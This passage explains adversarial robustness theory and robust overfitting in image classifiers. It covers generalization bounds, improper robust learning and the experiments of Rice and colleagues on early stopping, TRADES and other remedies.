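VC dimension takes no account of the size of a classifier's weights or of the actual training inputs. Rademacher complexity uses both. It measures how well a class can match random coin tosses. For each training input $x_i$, toss a coin to get $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$, find the function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose values agree best with the tosses, and average the agreement over all possible tosses:

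$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

A class of functions that can fit random noise can also fit accidental patterns in the training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, the population risk of every function in the class exceeds its empirical risk by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a small term that accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The same theorem holds for robust risk when the robust loss replaces the ordinary one.

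As in the Gaussian model, an attacker who shifts each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ can lower a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This amount is the same for every example, so in the coin-toss average it is multiplied by the average toss, which has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the weight vector $w$ has length at most $W$, its absolute weights can sum to as much as $W\sqrt{d}$. The attack therefore adds a term of order $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$.

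Yin and colleagues proved that this term is unavoidable up to a constant factor, and that the complexity under attack is never lower than without one. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to other limits on the attacker. They measure size by the $p$-norm, which is the ordinary length for $p=2$, the sum of absolute values for $p=1$ and the largest absolute value for $p=\infty$. If the weights have $p$-norm at most $W$ and the attacker's change has $r$-norm at most $\epsilon$, the extra term is at most

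$$\frac{\epsilon W}{2\sqrt{n}}\max\big(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big).$$

It grows with dimension exactly when $1/r + 1/p$ is less than 1.

For example, with 1,000 training pictures, each a vector of Euclidean length 10, and a weight vector of length at most 1, the complexity without an attack is at most $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.316$, however many pixels there are. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ per pixel adds up to 0.022 for pictures of 196 pixels, 0.044 for 784 and 0.089 for 3,136. Both parts shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so bringing the total back to 0.316 takes about 14%, 30% and 64% more examples. If the absolute weights instead sum to at most 1, the extra term is 0.0016 at every picture size, but this limit is much stricter for weights spread over many pixels.

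The dimension matters because it affects how far the attacker can move the whole image. Shifting each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 2.8 adds the same 0.044, and the formula for that attacker has no factor of $d$.

Yin and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with linear classifiers and 1,000 training images. They made smaller and larger versions of each picture, with 196 and 3,136 pixels, and kept its Euclidean length the same. They enlarged a picture by replacing each pixel with four pixels of half its value. The robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. However, for a linear classifier that gives the four copies equal weight, an attack of size $\epsilon$ on the enlarged picture does as much damage as one of size $2\epsilon$ on the original. The experiment supports the theorem, but it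 doesn't clearly separate the effect of more pixels from that of a relatively stronger attack.

Pixels aren't usually dimmer in real pictures that have more of them. If the typical pixel value stays the same, the length of a picture also grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so the ordinary complexity grows at the same rate as the extra term. The extra term is then a fixed fraction of the ordinary bound, equal to $\epsilon$ divided by twice the typical pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a typical pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this fraction is about 3%. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the robust gap to be much wider than the ordinary one for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10.

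The comparison is less precise for neural networks because the bounds with and without an attack cover somewhat different sets of networks. Without an attack, known bounds depend only logarithmically on the dimension if the weight matrices are small enough. Yin and colleagues showed that under attack the complexity is at least a constant times $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ for networks whose weight matrices have a limited product of spectral norms (the spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The bounds without an attack also limit the matrices in a second way.

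Upper bounds are harder to prove because there is no formula for the worst attack on a network. Yin and colleagues replaced the robust loss with a larger, computable quantity. For networks with one hidden layer, they obtained a bound with no explicit power of $d$ when the first layer's absolute weights are limited. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss itself. Their general bound for one hidden layer contains a factor of about $\sqrt{d(h+1)\log 36}$ for $h$ hidden units. For MNIST and 100 units, this factor is over 500, and offsetting it would take more than 250,000 times as many examples. They regard this dependence as a weakness of the bound, and prove another that replaces the factor with quantities computed from the data.

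As a remedy, the theory suggests penalizing the sum of the absolute weights during training. Yin and colleagues found that this penalty narrowed the robust gap on MNIST for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network under PGD. They reported only the gap, which can also narrow because robust training accuracy falls.

### A learner may have to leave its class

The bounds so far rely on uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, training risk is close to population risk for every classifier in the class at once. The classifier with the lowest training risk then has nearly the lowest population risk in the class. In standard classification, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that uniform convergence can fail for the robust risk while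 another learner still succeeds.

They distinguished proper learners, which must output a classifier from the class, from improper learners, which may output any classifier. They constructed a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has, even when the class contains a classifier with no robust error.

In this construction, training examples never reveal where a classifier is vulnerable. The construction uses 300 points whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class answers $+1$ on all 300 points but is fragile at 100 of them, meaning that it answers $-1$ at one location inside each of their perturbation sets. The class has one classifier for every choice of 100 points, and no two classifiers answer $-1$ at the same location, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

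Now suppose the data come evenly from the 200 points where one of these classifiers is robust, all with label $+1$. A learner with 100 examples sees at most half of these points. It must output a classifier that is fragile at 100 points. It can avoid the points it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others belong to the data. Averaged over the possible choices of the 200 points, at least 50 of its fragile points belong to the data, so its average robust error is at least 25%. More examples would solve this case, so Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such classes, one for each number of examples, while keeping the VC dimension at 1.

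An improper learner can predict $+1$ everywhere and make no mistakes. That rule isn't in the class, because every classifier in the class changes its prediction under an allowed perturbation of some input.

Montasser and colleagues also proved the positive half of their title. If a class has finite VC dimension, some improper learner can learn it robustly against any perturbation set. When the class contains a classifier with no robust error, the learner works as follows:

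1. It draws many small subsets of the training set, each of a size proportional to the VC dimension, and finds a classifier for each that is robust on it.
2. It expands the training set to include every allowed version of every example. Versions that all the candidate classifiers treat alike count as one, so the expanded set is finite.
3. It runs boosting, a procedure that repeatedly picks a candidate with less than one third error on the expanded set and then gives more weight to the versions that candidate got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every version.
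4. It keeps a small selection of these classifiers, chosen so that the share of correct votes falls by less than 1/18 on any version. A majority is still right everywhere, and the output is their majority vote.

The vote is robust on the whole training set, but only a small number of training examples determine it. The remaining examples act much like a test set that the vote has already passed, which is why it also works on new data. To reach a robust error of $\eta$ with high probability, the learner needs at most on the order of

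$$\frac{D\,D^*}{\eta}\log\frac{D\,D^*}{\eta}$$

examples, where $D$ is the VC dimension and $D^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which one gets by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual is always below $2^{D+1}$, so a class with $D = 10$ could have a product $DD^*$ of about 20,000. For halfspaces $D^*$ is only proportional to $D$, and the product grows as $d^2$. This is worse than the earlier bound of Cullina and colleagues, which is nearly linear in $d$ and needs only a proper learner. When the class contains no perfectly robust classifier, a similar bound holds with $\eta^2$ in place of $\eta$ and further logarithmic factors.

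The majority vote also improved an older guarantee for attackers who choose from a list of $k$ changes. The number of examples now grows as roughly $\log k$ instead of $k\log k$. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates the general guarantee with the same caveat, that the number of examples is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but it isn't necessary. For example, if the attacker can turn any input into any other, only classifiers that give the same answer everywhere can be robust. If one of these makes no mistakes, a single labeled example is enough to identify it, even when the class contains every possible function. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues proposed a smaller quantity, the robust shattering dimension, and proved that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to it. They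 left open whether a finite robust shattering dimension is enough for robust learning.

The theorem rules out a general argument that low robust training error leads to low robust test error whenever the VC dimension is finite. But the proof doesn't establish that ordinary adversarial training fails because it is proper. Whether a learner is proper depends on how the class is defined, and a majority vote of networks is itself a larger network. The new learner also has to find classifiers that are exactly robust on its subsets, which PGD training doesn't guarantee.

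### Networks large enough to fit but too small to generalize

Sample complexity measures how much data is needed to find a good robust classifier, assuming the hypothesis class contains one. But a network of practical size may not be able to represent such a classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied this possibility for ReLU networks and two well-separated classes. A modestly over-parameterized network can reach high robust accuracy on the training set, but on some distributions a constant robust generalization gap remains unless the network's size is exponential in the dimension $d$.

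An invented example shows how standard accuracy can be easy while robust accuracy requires an enormous network. Let each input have 30 coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$, so that it sits at one of about a billion corners of a cube. A coin toss assigns each corner a label, and one more coordinate repeats the label as $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. A standard classifier only has to read this last coordinate. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can erase it, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the other 30 coordinates. Such a classifier exists, because any two corners are 2 apart in at least one coordinate. However, a network with $N$ weights of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions, while there are $2^{2^{30}}$ ways to label the corners. For some labellings, then, any network that is right on every corner needs at least $2^{30}/32$ weights, or about 34 million. With 50 coordinates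 instead of 30, the number is about 35 trillion.

A much smaller network can fit 1,000 training examples robustly, because it needs to be right only around 1,000 corners. More data wouldn't help a network that is too small. If the training set covered every corner, the network's robust training accuracy would fall to the level of its robust test accuracy.

Li and colleagues also give a more favorable bound for data that lie on a surface with $k$ intrinsic dimensions, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. In that case, a network of size $\exp(O(k))$ is enough for low robust test error. Photographs plausibly have this structure, since most combinations of pixel values look like static, but the bound is useful only if $k$ is very small.

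*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies a related idea to networks trained without an attack. When the perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data, a network that only minimizes its ordinary training loss can learn simple features and miss the more complex robust ones. This helps explain why standard networks are fragile, but it is less informative about adversarial training, which includes the perturbed data in the training loss.

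### Applying worst-case bounds to trained networks

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians. Worst-case lower bounds prove only that some hard distribution exists. Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the hidden weak spots and randomly labelled corners used in the proofs and examples. The upper bounds do apply to photographs, but for networks they are usually too loose to predict accuracy.

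The expressive-power result comes closest to what researchers see on CIFAR-10. It shows that the wide robust gap there could come from a network that is too small, though a lack of data could also produce it. Training the same network on more images should raise robust test accuracy if data are the bottleneck, but if size is the bottleneck, robust test accuracy should barely move while robust training accuracy falls.

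None of these bounds predicts robust overfitting. The architecture is fixed during training, so its VC dimension is the same at the best epoch as at the last. A Rademacher bound can loosen if the weights grow during training, but a looser upper bound doesn't imply a higher test error. Stability bounds suit this problem better because they track, over the course of training, how much replacing one training example would change the network.

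## 2020: robust accuracy falls late in training

Before 2020, people who trained image networks had little reason to stop early. They usually took a network with far more weights than it seemed to need and trained it to convergence, the point where the training loss stops falling. Its test error usually kept falling even after it had fitted every training picture, although according to classical statistics such a network should fit accidents in its training set and do worse on new data. Early stopping had been known as a remedy for overfitting in neural networks since at least 1990, but few people relied on it. Many did save the checkpoint (a copy of the weights) with the best score, but in ordinary training this tended to come from the end of the run.

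Rice and colleagues reported at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020 that adversarial training does not follow this pattern. In the more than 75 networks they trained, robust test error typically reached its lowest point well before the end of training and then rose.

### Best and final robust error on four datasets

The experiments covered SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used two attacks on each dataset. One limited the change to each pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), and the other limited the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$). On the three smaller datasets, both attacks used ten PGD steps.

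Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They started the learning rate, which scales every update to the weights, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. On SVHN, they started it at 0.01. Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, a standard design with 18 layers. For the main CIFAR-10 result, they used a larger Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10, meaning that most layers have ten times as many channels as in the narrowest version.

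In the table below, the best robust error is the lowest at any epoch, and the final error is the average over the last five epochs. All errors are percentages of the test set.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best robust checkpoint | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
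| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| | $\ell_2$ | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in every row. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, standard error fell slightly over the same period, so a developer who tracked only accuracy on unmodified pictures would have thought the network was still improving. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test pictures behind such a decline, those that withstand an attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. The last network still classifies more than 95% of them correctly when they are unmodified, but a smaller change is now enough to fool it.

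The decline also depends on attack strength. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ attack caused fewer errors than the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and robust error rose much less. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four $\ell_\infty$ limits on CIFAR-10 and finds that the decline is more severe at larger limits and fairly mild at 2/255.

The ImageNet rows show the largest rises, but they are the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that another team had released, and they couldn't find out how long the $\ell_\infty$ network had already been trained. That network's robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Standard error on ImageNet also rose by 13.5 points, so these networks were getting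 worse at recognizing pictures in general, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. The paper gives the limit of the $\ell_2$ attack on ImageNet inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3, so the table leaves it out.

### The first drop in the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint comes shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. A log in *robust overfitting*, the code repository that Rice, Wong and Kolter released with their paper, shows this for a ResNet-18 whose learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.006 at epoch 100. Just before the drop, robust accuracy was 47.1% on the training set and 46.1% on the test set. By epoch 105, they had risen to 58.1% and 54.0%. When the run ended at epoch 149, robust training accuracy had reached 67.0%, but robust test accuracy had fallen to 50.1%.

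Lowering the learning rate was still worthwhile, since the network ended up more robust than it had been before the drop. But the robust generalization gap grew from 1 point to 4 and then to 17, so most of it opened after the best checkpoint. Part of each very wide gap that earlier researchers measured on CIFAR-10 after long training therefore came from the length of the run. This doesn't settle whether the dataset is too small, because stopping at epoch 105 leaves a narrow gap only because the network isn't very robust on its training images either.

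Robust test accuracy peaks later when the learning rate drops later. In three other logs from the repository, the learning rate fell to 0.01 at epochs 60, 70 and 80, and robust test accuracy peaked at epochs 64, 76 and 83 respectively. Accuracy then fell by about 3 to 5 points in all three runs before epoch 110. The total number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

Robust overfitting may not require a drop in the learning rate, though. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any drop, after only nine epochs in the $\ell_2$ run. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust accuracy starts to decline once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN rate was below it from the start. Researchers still disagree about why small updates would have this effect.

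If an abrupt drop were to blame, lowering the learning rate more gently should help. They tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10:

- nine small reductions over 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero
- a cycle that rises to 0.2 and then returns to zero

These gentler schedules made the error curves smoother, but robust overfitting remained. The best checkpoint under each was worse than the best one under the abrupt schedule.

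Adjusting the abrupt schedule helped very little. Dropping the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%. Dropping it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. A higher starting rate of 0.3 made robust accuracy fall much more slowly later in training, but the best robust error was 48.7%.

A short training schedule can end before robust accuracy starts to fall. With single-step FGSM training and a 50-epoch cycle, the final robust error was 53.2%, about the same as that of the best checkpoint in a 200-epoch run. This works only if the number of epochs is chosen well, because too few leave the network undertrained and too many bring back robust overfitting.

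Newer optimizers don't remove the problem either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that Muon, which changes the geometry of each weight update, speeds up the early and middle stages of adversarial training, but that the last checkpoint can still be much less robust than the best one.

In all these runs, robust accuracy declines over many epochs. Catastrophic overfitting is far more sudden. In a run from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust accuracy falls from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch.

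### Early stopping and the apparent progress since 2017

By 2020, researchers had published several methods that they said improved on Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. The best known was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Its loss adds the ordinary loss on the unmodified picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked versions. Raising the weight of the penalty favours robustness over standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and many researchers regarded this as a substantial advance.

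Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training does as well as Zhang and colleagues' method if it stops at the right time. Its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3% with the same kind of network and 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used.

The released code for TRADES in effect used early stopping. The paper's schedule lowers the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ends at epoch 100, but the code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for the full 100 epochs, the best checkpoint came just after that drop. On a longer 200-epoch schedule, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

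Those last two figures come from different attacks. The 44.1% is from the attack in the TRADES code, and the 50.6% is from Rice and colleagues' own version of PGD, which is slightly stronger. Their attack gives the following comparison:

| Method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

PGD training is 1.8 points better at the best checkpoint, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at the end. Neither difference is large, and each method was run only once. However, comparing TRADES at its best checkpoint with PGD training at the end makes TRADES look 6.4 points better, and nearly all of that comes from the stopping time. PGD training also had a lower error rate on unmodified pictures at the best checkpoint, 13.9% against 15.9% for TRADES.

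Early stopping probably helped against more than the attack used to pick the checkpoint, judging by a later test. In April 2020, the developers of AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, evaluated the released CIFAR-10 networks. According to *robust overfitting*, the early-stopped PGD network ranked fifth overall and first among defences that used no additional data.

Rice and colleagues also claimed that early stopping matches virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. Their experiments support this for TRADES, the strongest competitor, but they didn't retrain the other methods. It is hard to dispute the narrower lesson that a comparison between two training methods means little unless both use the same stopping rule.

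That lesson still applies to newer work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a training method called BETA-AT and reports both its best and its last checkpoint. The method doesn't suffer from robust overfitting, and its last checkpoint is clearly more robust than those of PGD training and TRADES. With early stopping, the three methods perform about equally well. BETA-AT therefore removes the need to choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't improve on the best robustness of the other two methods.

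### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints in these comparisons by their error on the test set, which is meant to estimate how a finished network performs on new pictures. Picking them this way makes the estimated error too low, because it favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those particular test pictures.

If ten networks all have a true robust error of 47% and each is measured on its own sample of 1,000 pictures, the measurements will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the lowest will typically be near 44.6%. With samples of 10,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the lowest will typically be near 46.2%. Checkpoints from one run are similar networks measured on the same pictures, so their measured errors tend to be too high or too low together. The bias from choosing the checkpoint with the lowest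 measured error should therefore be even smaller, and it can't explain a rise of 8 points.

A checkpoint should be chosen by its robust error on a validation set of held-out training pictures, and the test set should be used only once, at the end. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint with the lowest robust validation error had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint by test error.

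A validation set of 1,000 pictures is too small to rank neighbouring epochs reliably, since their true errors often differ by less than the 1.6 points of chance variation. But several epochs around the peak are almost equally good, so the validation set only had to distinguish them from much later epochs. The validation and test curves followed each other closely. The experiment used one dataset and one network, but it showed that the gains from early stopping did not come from looking at the test set.

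Early stopping has to select checkpoints by accuracy on attacked validation images, because standard accuracy usually keeps improving while robust accuracy declines and would often favour a late checkpoint. This takes somewhat more compute, because the validation set needs a fresh PGD attack after every epoch. Early stopping also lowers standard accuracy slightly, by about half a point for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

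Both drawbacks are small, and the method has become routine. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation set at each epoch and uses the result to decide when to stop training. For networks that must withstand several kinds of attack, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* selects the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy against all of them together, since a checkpoint that does well against one may do badly against another.

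### Penalties and altered training pictures

Early stopping limits the loss of robust accuracy, but a remedy that prevented the decline might let the network keep improving. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and the $\ell_\infty$ attack, Rice and colleagues tried the standard remedies for ordinary overfitting. The table gives the best setting they found for each remedy.

| Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best robust checkpoint |
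|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.4 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 19.0 |
| Extra unlabeled pictures | 40.2 | 47.1 | 17.2 |

For early stopping, the final error is the error of the checkpoint chosen using the validation set. Rice and colleagues give two different final errors for the $\ell_2$ penalty, both well above the error with early stopping.

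The two penalties add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. The $\ell_1$ penalty, which Yin and colleagues had recommended, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the $\ell_2$ penalty to the sum of their squares. On CIFAR-10, a weak penalty left robust overfitting in place. A strong one made the training and test curves coincide, but only by making the network worse on both sets. No setting in between both prevented the decline and kept the error low.

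Cutout hides a randomly placed square of each training picture, so the network can't rely on any one part. Larger squares weakened the decline without stopping it. The best size was 14 by 14 pixels, in pictures of 32 by 32.

Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, with labels blended in the same proportion. It came closest to preventing the decline in robust accuracy, as robust test error kept falling during training, although with a lot of noise. But the error was still 49.1% at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with cutout or mixup gave 46.7% and 46.3%, respectively, which is too close to the result of early stopping alone to count as an improvement.

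Only extra data clearly did better. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images, using a standard classifier to label them, and the best robust error fell to 40.2%. The final error was 47.1%, but this gap has a different cause from the gaps in the other rows. The smoothed error curve was nearly flat, while the error at individual epochs varied over a range of almost 10 percentage points, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered.

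### Larger networks

The remaining possible cause was network size. In ordinary training, test error often follows a double descent as networks grow, falling, rising and then falling again. The second fall is one of the usual justifications for training networks that look far too large. Some researchers regard longer training as another way of making a model more complex. On that view, larger networks and longer training should both eventually reduce test error.

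Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 with width factors from 1 to 20. As width increased, robust test error followed a double descent. The second fall began at a width factor of about 5, well before the network was large enough to fit all the attacked training images. But robust overfitting occurred at every width.

| Width factor | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
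| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, lowered the best robust error by 1.4 points. Stopping the smaller network at the right epoch lowered its error by 8.2 points and saved computation. Li and colleagues later proved that a network can be too small to classify robustly even when it fits its training set, which is consistent with the benefit of the larger network.

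Longer training and larger networks therefore had opposite effects on robust test error, although both lowered robust training error. The runs lasted 200 epochs, so robust test error might improve again after much longer training, but none of the curves showed signs of this.

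## Since 2020: competing explanations of robust overfitting

Larger networks lower robust test error, while longer training raises it, so excess capacity alone can't explain robust overfitting. Since 2020, researchers have looked for the cause in the labels, the shape of the loss, particular training images, the strength of the attack and the features the network uses. Most of these explanations come with a remedy that works fairly well, so it is hard to tell which is right.

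### Labels that are too confident for attacked pictures

Image classifiers usually train on one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to these labels. Some pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer. For an attacked picture of a cat near the boundary with "dog", 60% cat and 40% dog might be a sensible prediction. But that prediction has a loss of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and the loss approaches zero only as the network becomes certain of "cat". Late in training, the network becomes certain by memorizing the picture.

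Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the perturbation itself. An attack changes how likely each class is, but the perturbed image keeps its original label. This mismatch acts like label noise even when every label in the dataset is correct.

Networks can memorize adversarial examples. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy. PGD training failed to converge on the same data because its gradient changes abruptly with small changes in the weights. It did converge when the loss on clean images dominated early training.

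It is less clear whether such memorization causes robust overfitting on correctly labelled data. Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small $\epsilon$, where attacked images match their labels better. They also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by each network's robust loss. The Kendall coefficient was 0.85, so the two rankings put about 92% of pairs in the same order. This suggests that which images are hard depends largely on the dataset, but an image can be hard even when its label is suitable.

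The natural remedy is to soften the labels. Label smoothing moves the same share of the probability from the correct class to the others for every picture. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each picture and penalizes departures from it. Co-teaching trains two networks that filter out suspicious examples for each other. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

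| Method | Ten-step PGD, best | Ten-step PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.6 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| With label smoothing | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| With co-teaching | 51.3 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.8 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 |

Label smoothing removes less than half of the decline under PGD, while temporal ensembling removes almost all of it. This difference fits the idea that only some labels are unsuitable, but temporal ensembling also holds every prediction near its earlier values, so it would slow harmful late changes whatever their cause.

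### Sharp loss landscapes and adversarial weight perturbation

A minimum of the training loss is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it doesn't. Adversarial training reaches sharper minima as robust overfitting sets in. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, tested whether preventing this would help. Their method attacks the weights as well as the pictures:

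$$\min_\theta \max_{v\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $v$ is a small change to the weights, typically limited in each layer to 1% of the norm of that layer's weights. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a robust loss of 0.1, but the worst such change raises it to 0.15 for the first and to 1.0 for the second. The two are equally good under ordinary adversarial training, but the first, which is flatter, is much better under this objective.

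Weight perturbation reduces robust overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared it with PGD training in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.9% at the best checkpoint to 45.9% at the end of PGD training, but stayed at about 53.3% with weight perturbation. With a smaller network on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 19.8% with PGD training and from 25.2% to 25.0% with weight perturbation.

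Flatness with respect to the weights also tracked the robust generalization gap more reliably than other measures of complexity in a comparison by Dong and colleagues. They compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. The sum of absolute weights, the product of spectral norms and the curvature of the loss with respect to the input were sometimes lower for the random-label networks, even though those networks have very large gaps.

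These results are weaker evidence for flatness as a cause than they seem, because weight perturbation both keeps the minimum flat and makes the training images harder to fit, so robust training loss stays high. Any benefit could therefore come from flatness or from the network memorizing less. Weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights over training, separates the two explanations a little. The averaged network is flatter than the one being trained, yet Wang and colleagues saw its accuracy under AutoAttack fall from 49.9% to 43.8%.

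### Easy pictures or hard ones

Two papers seem to disagree about which training images cause robust overfitting. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to images with a small robust loss, and its remedy, MLCAT, raises the loss on those images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to hard images, whose loss is large.

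Much of the conflict comes from when each team measures the loss. Yu and colleagues use the loss at the current step, while Liu and colleagues rank images by their average loss over training. An image that the network gets wrong for 100 epochs and then memorizes has a high average loss but a small current loss, so Liu and colleagues count it as hard and Yu and colleagues count it as small-loss data.

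An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that there are many such pictures. They collected attacked training pictures that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on the same altered pictures. The later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly if the learning rate had not dropped, but most of them correctly if it had.

The papers disagree about images that are easy from the start. If low current loss is harmful in itself, removing these images late in training should reduce robust overfitting. If only memorizing hard images is harmful, removing the easy ones should have no effect or make overfitting worse, because it discards useful data.

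### An attack too weak for the optimizer

Robust accuracy usually starts to decline soon after the learning rate drops, even though the images and labels stay the same. Wang and colleagues therefore treat adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the optimizer that updates the weights. Robustness levels off while the learning rate is too high for the optimizer to fit the fine patterns that the attack adds, and declines once smaller steps let it fit them.

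Fitting these patterns can make a network easier to attack on new pictures. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a training picture of a cat as a dog by adding a faint dog-like pattern. After the learning rate drops, the network learns to classify the picture as a cat despite the pattern, and so associates the pattern with cats. An attacker can then make the network classify a new picture of a dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern that dogs already have.

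This account predicts that if attacks made the model misclassify many training cats as dogs before the learning-rate drop, the model will misclassify more test dogs as cats after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which grew after the drop and stayed near zero without one. The table of test errors by class also became more symmetric. None of the other explanations obviously predicts either result.

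They also varied each side of the contest:

- With no drop in the learning rate, robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training. With a drop, it began at once, whenever the drop came.
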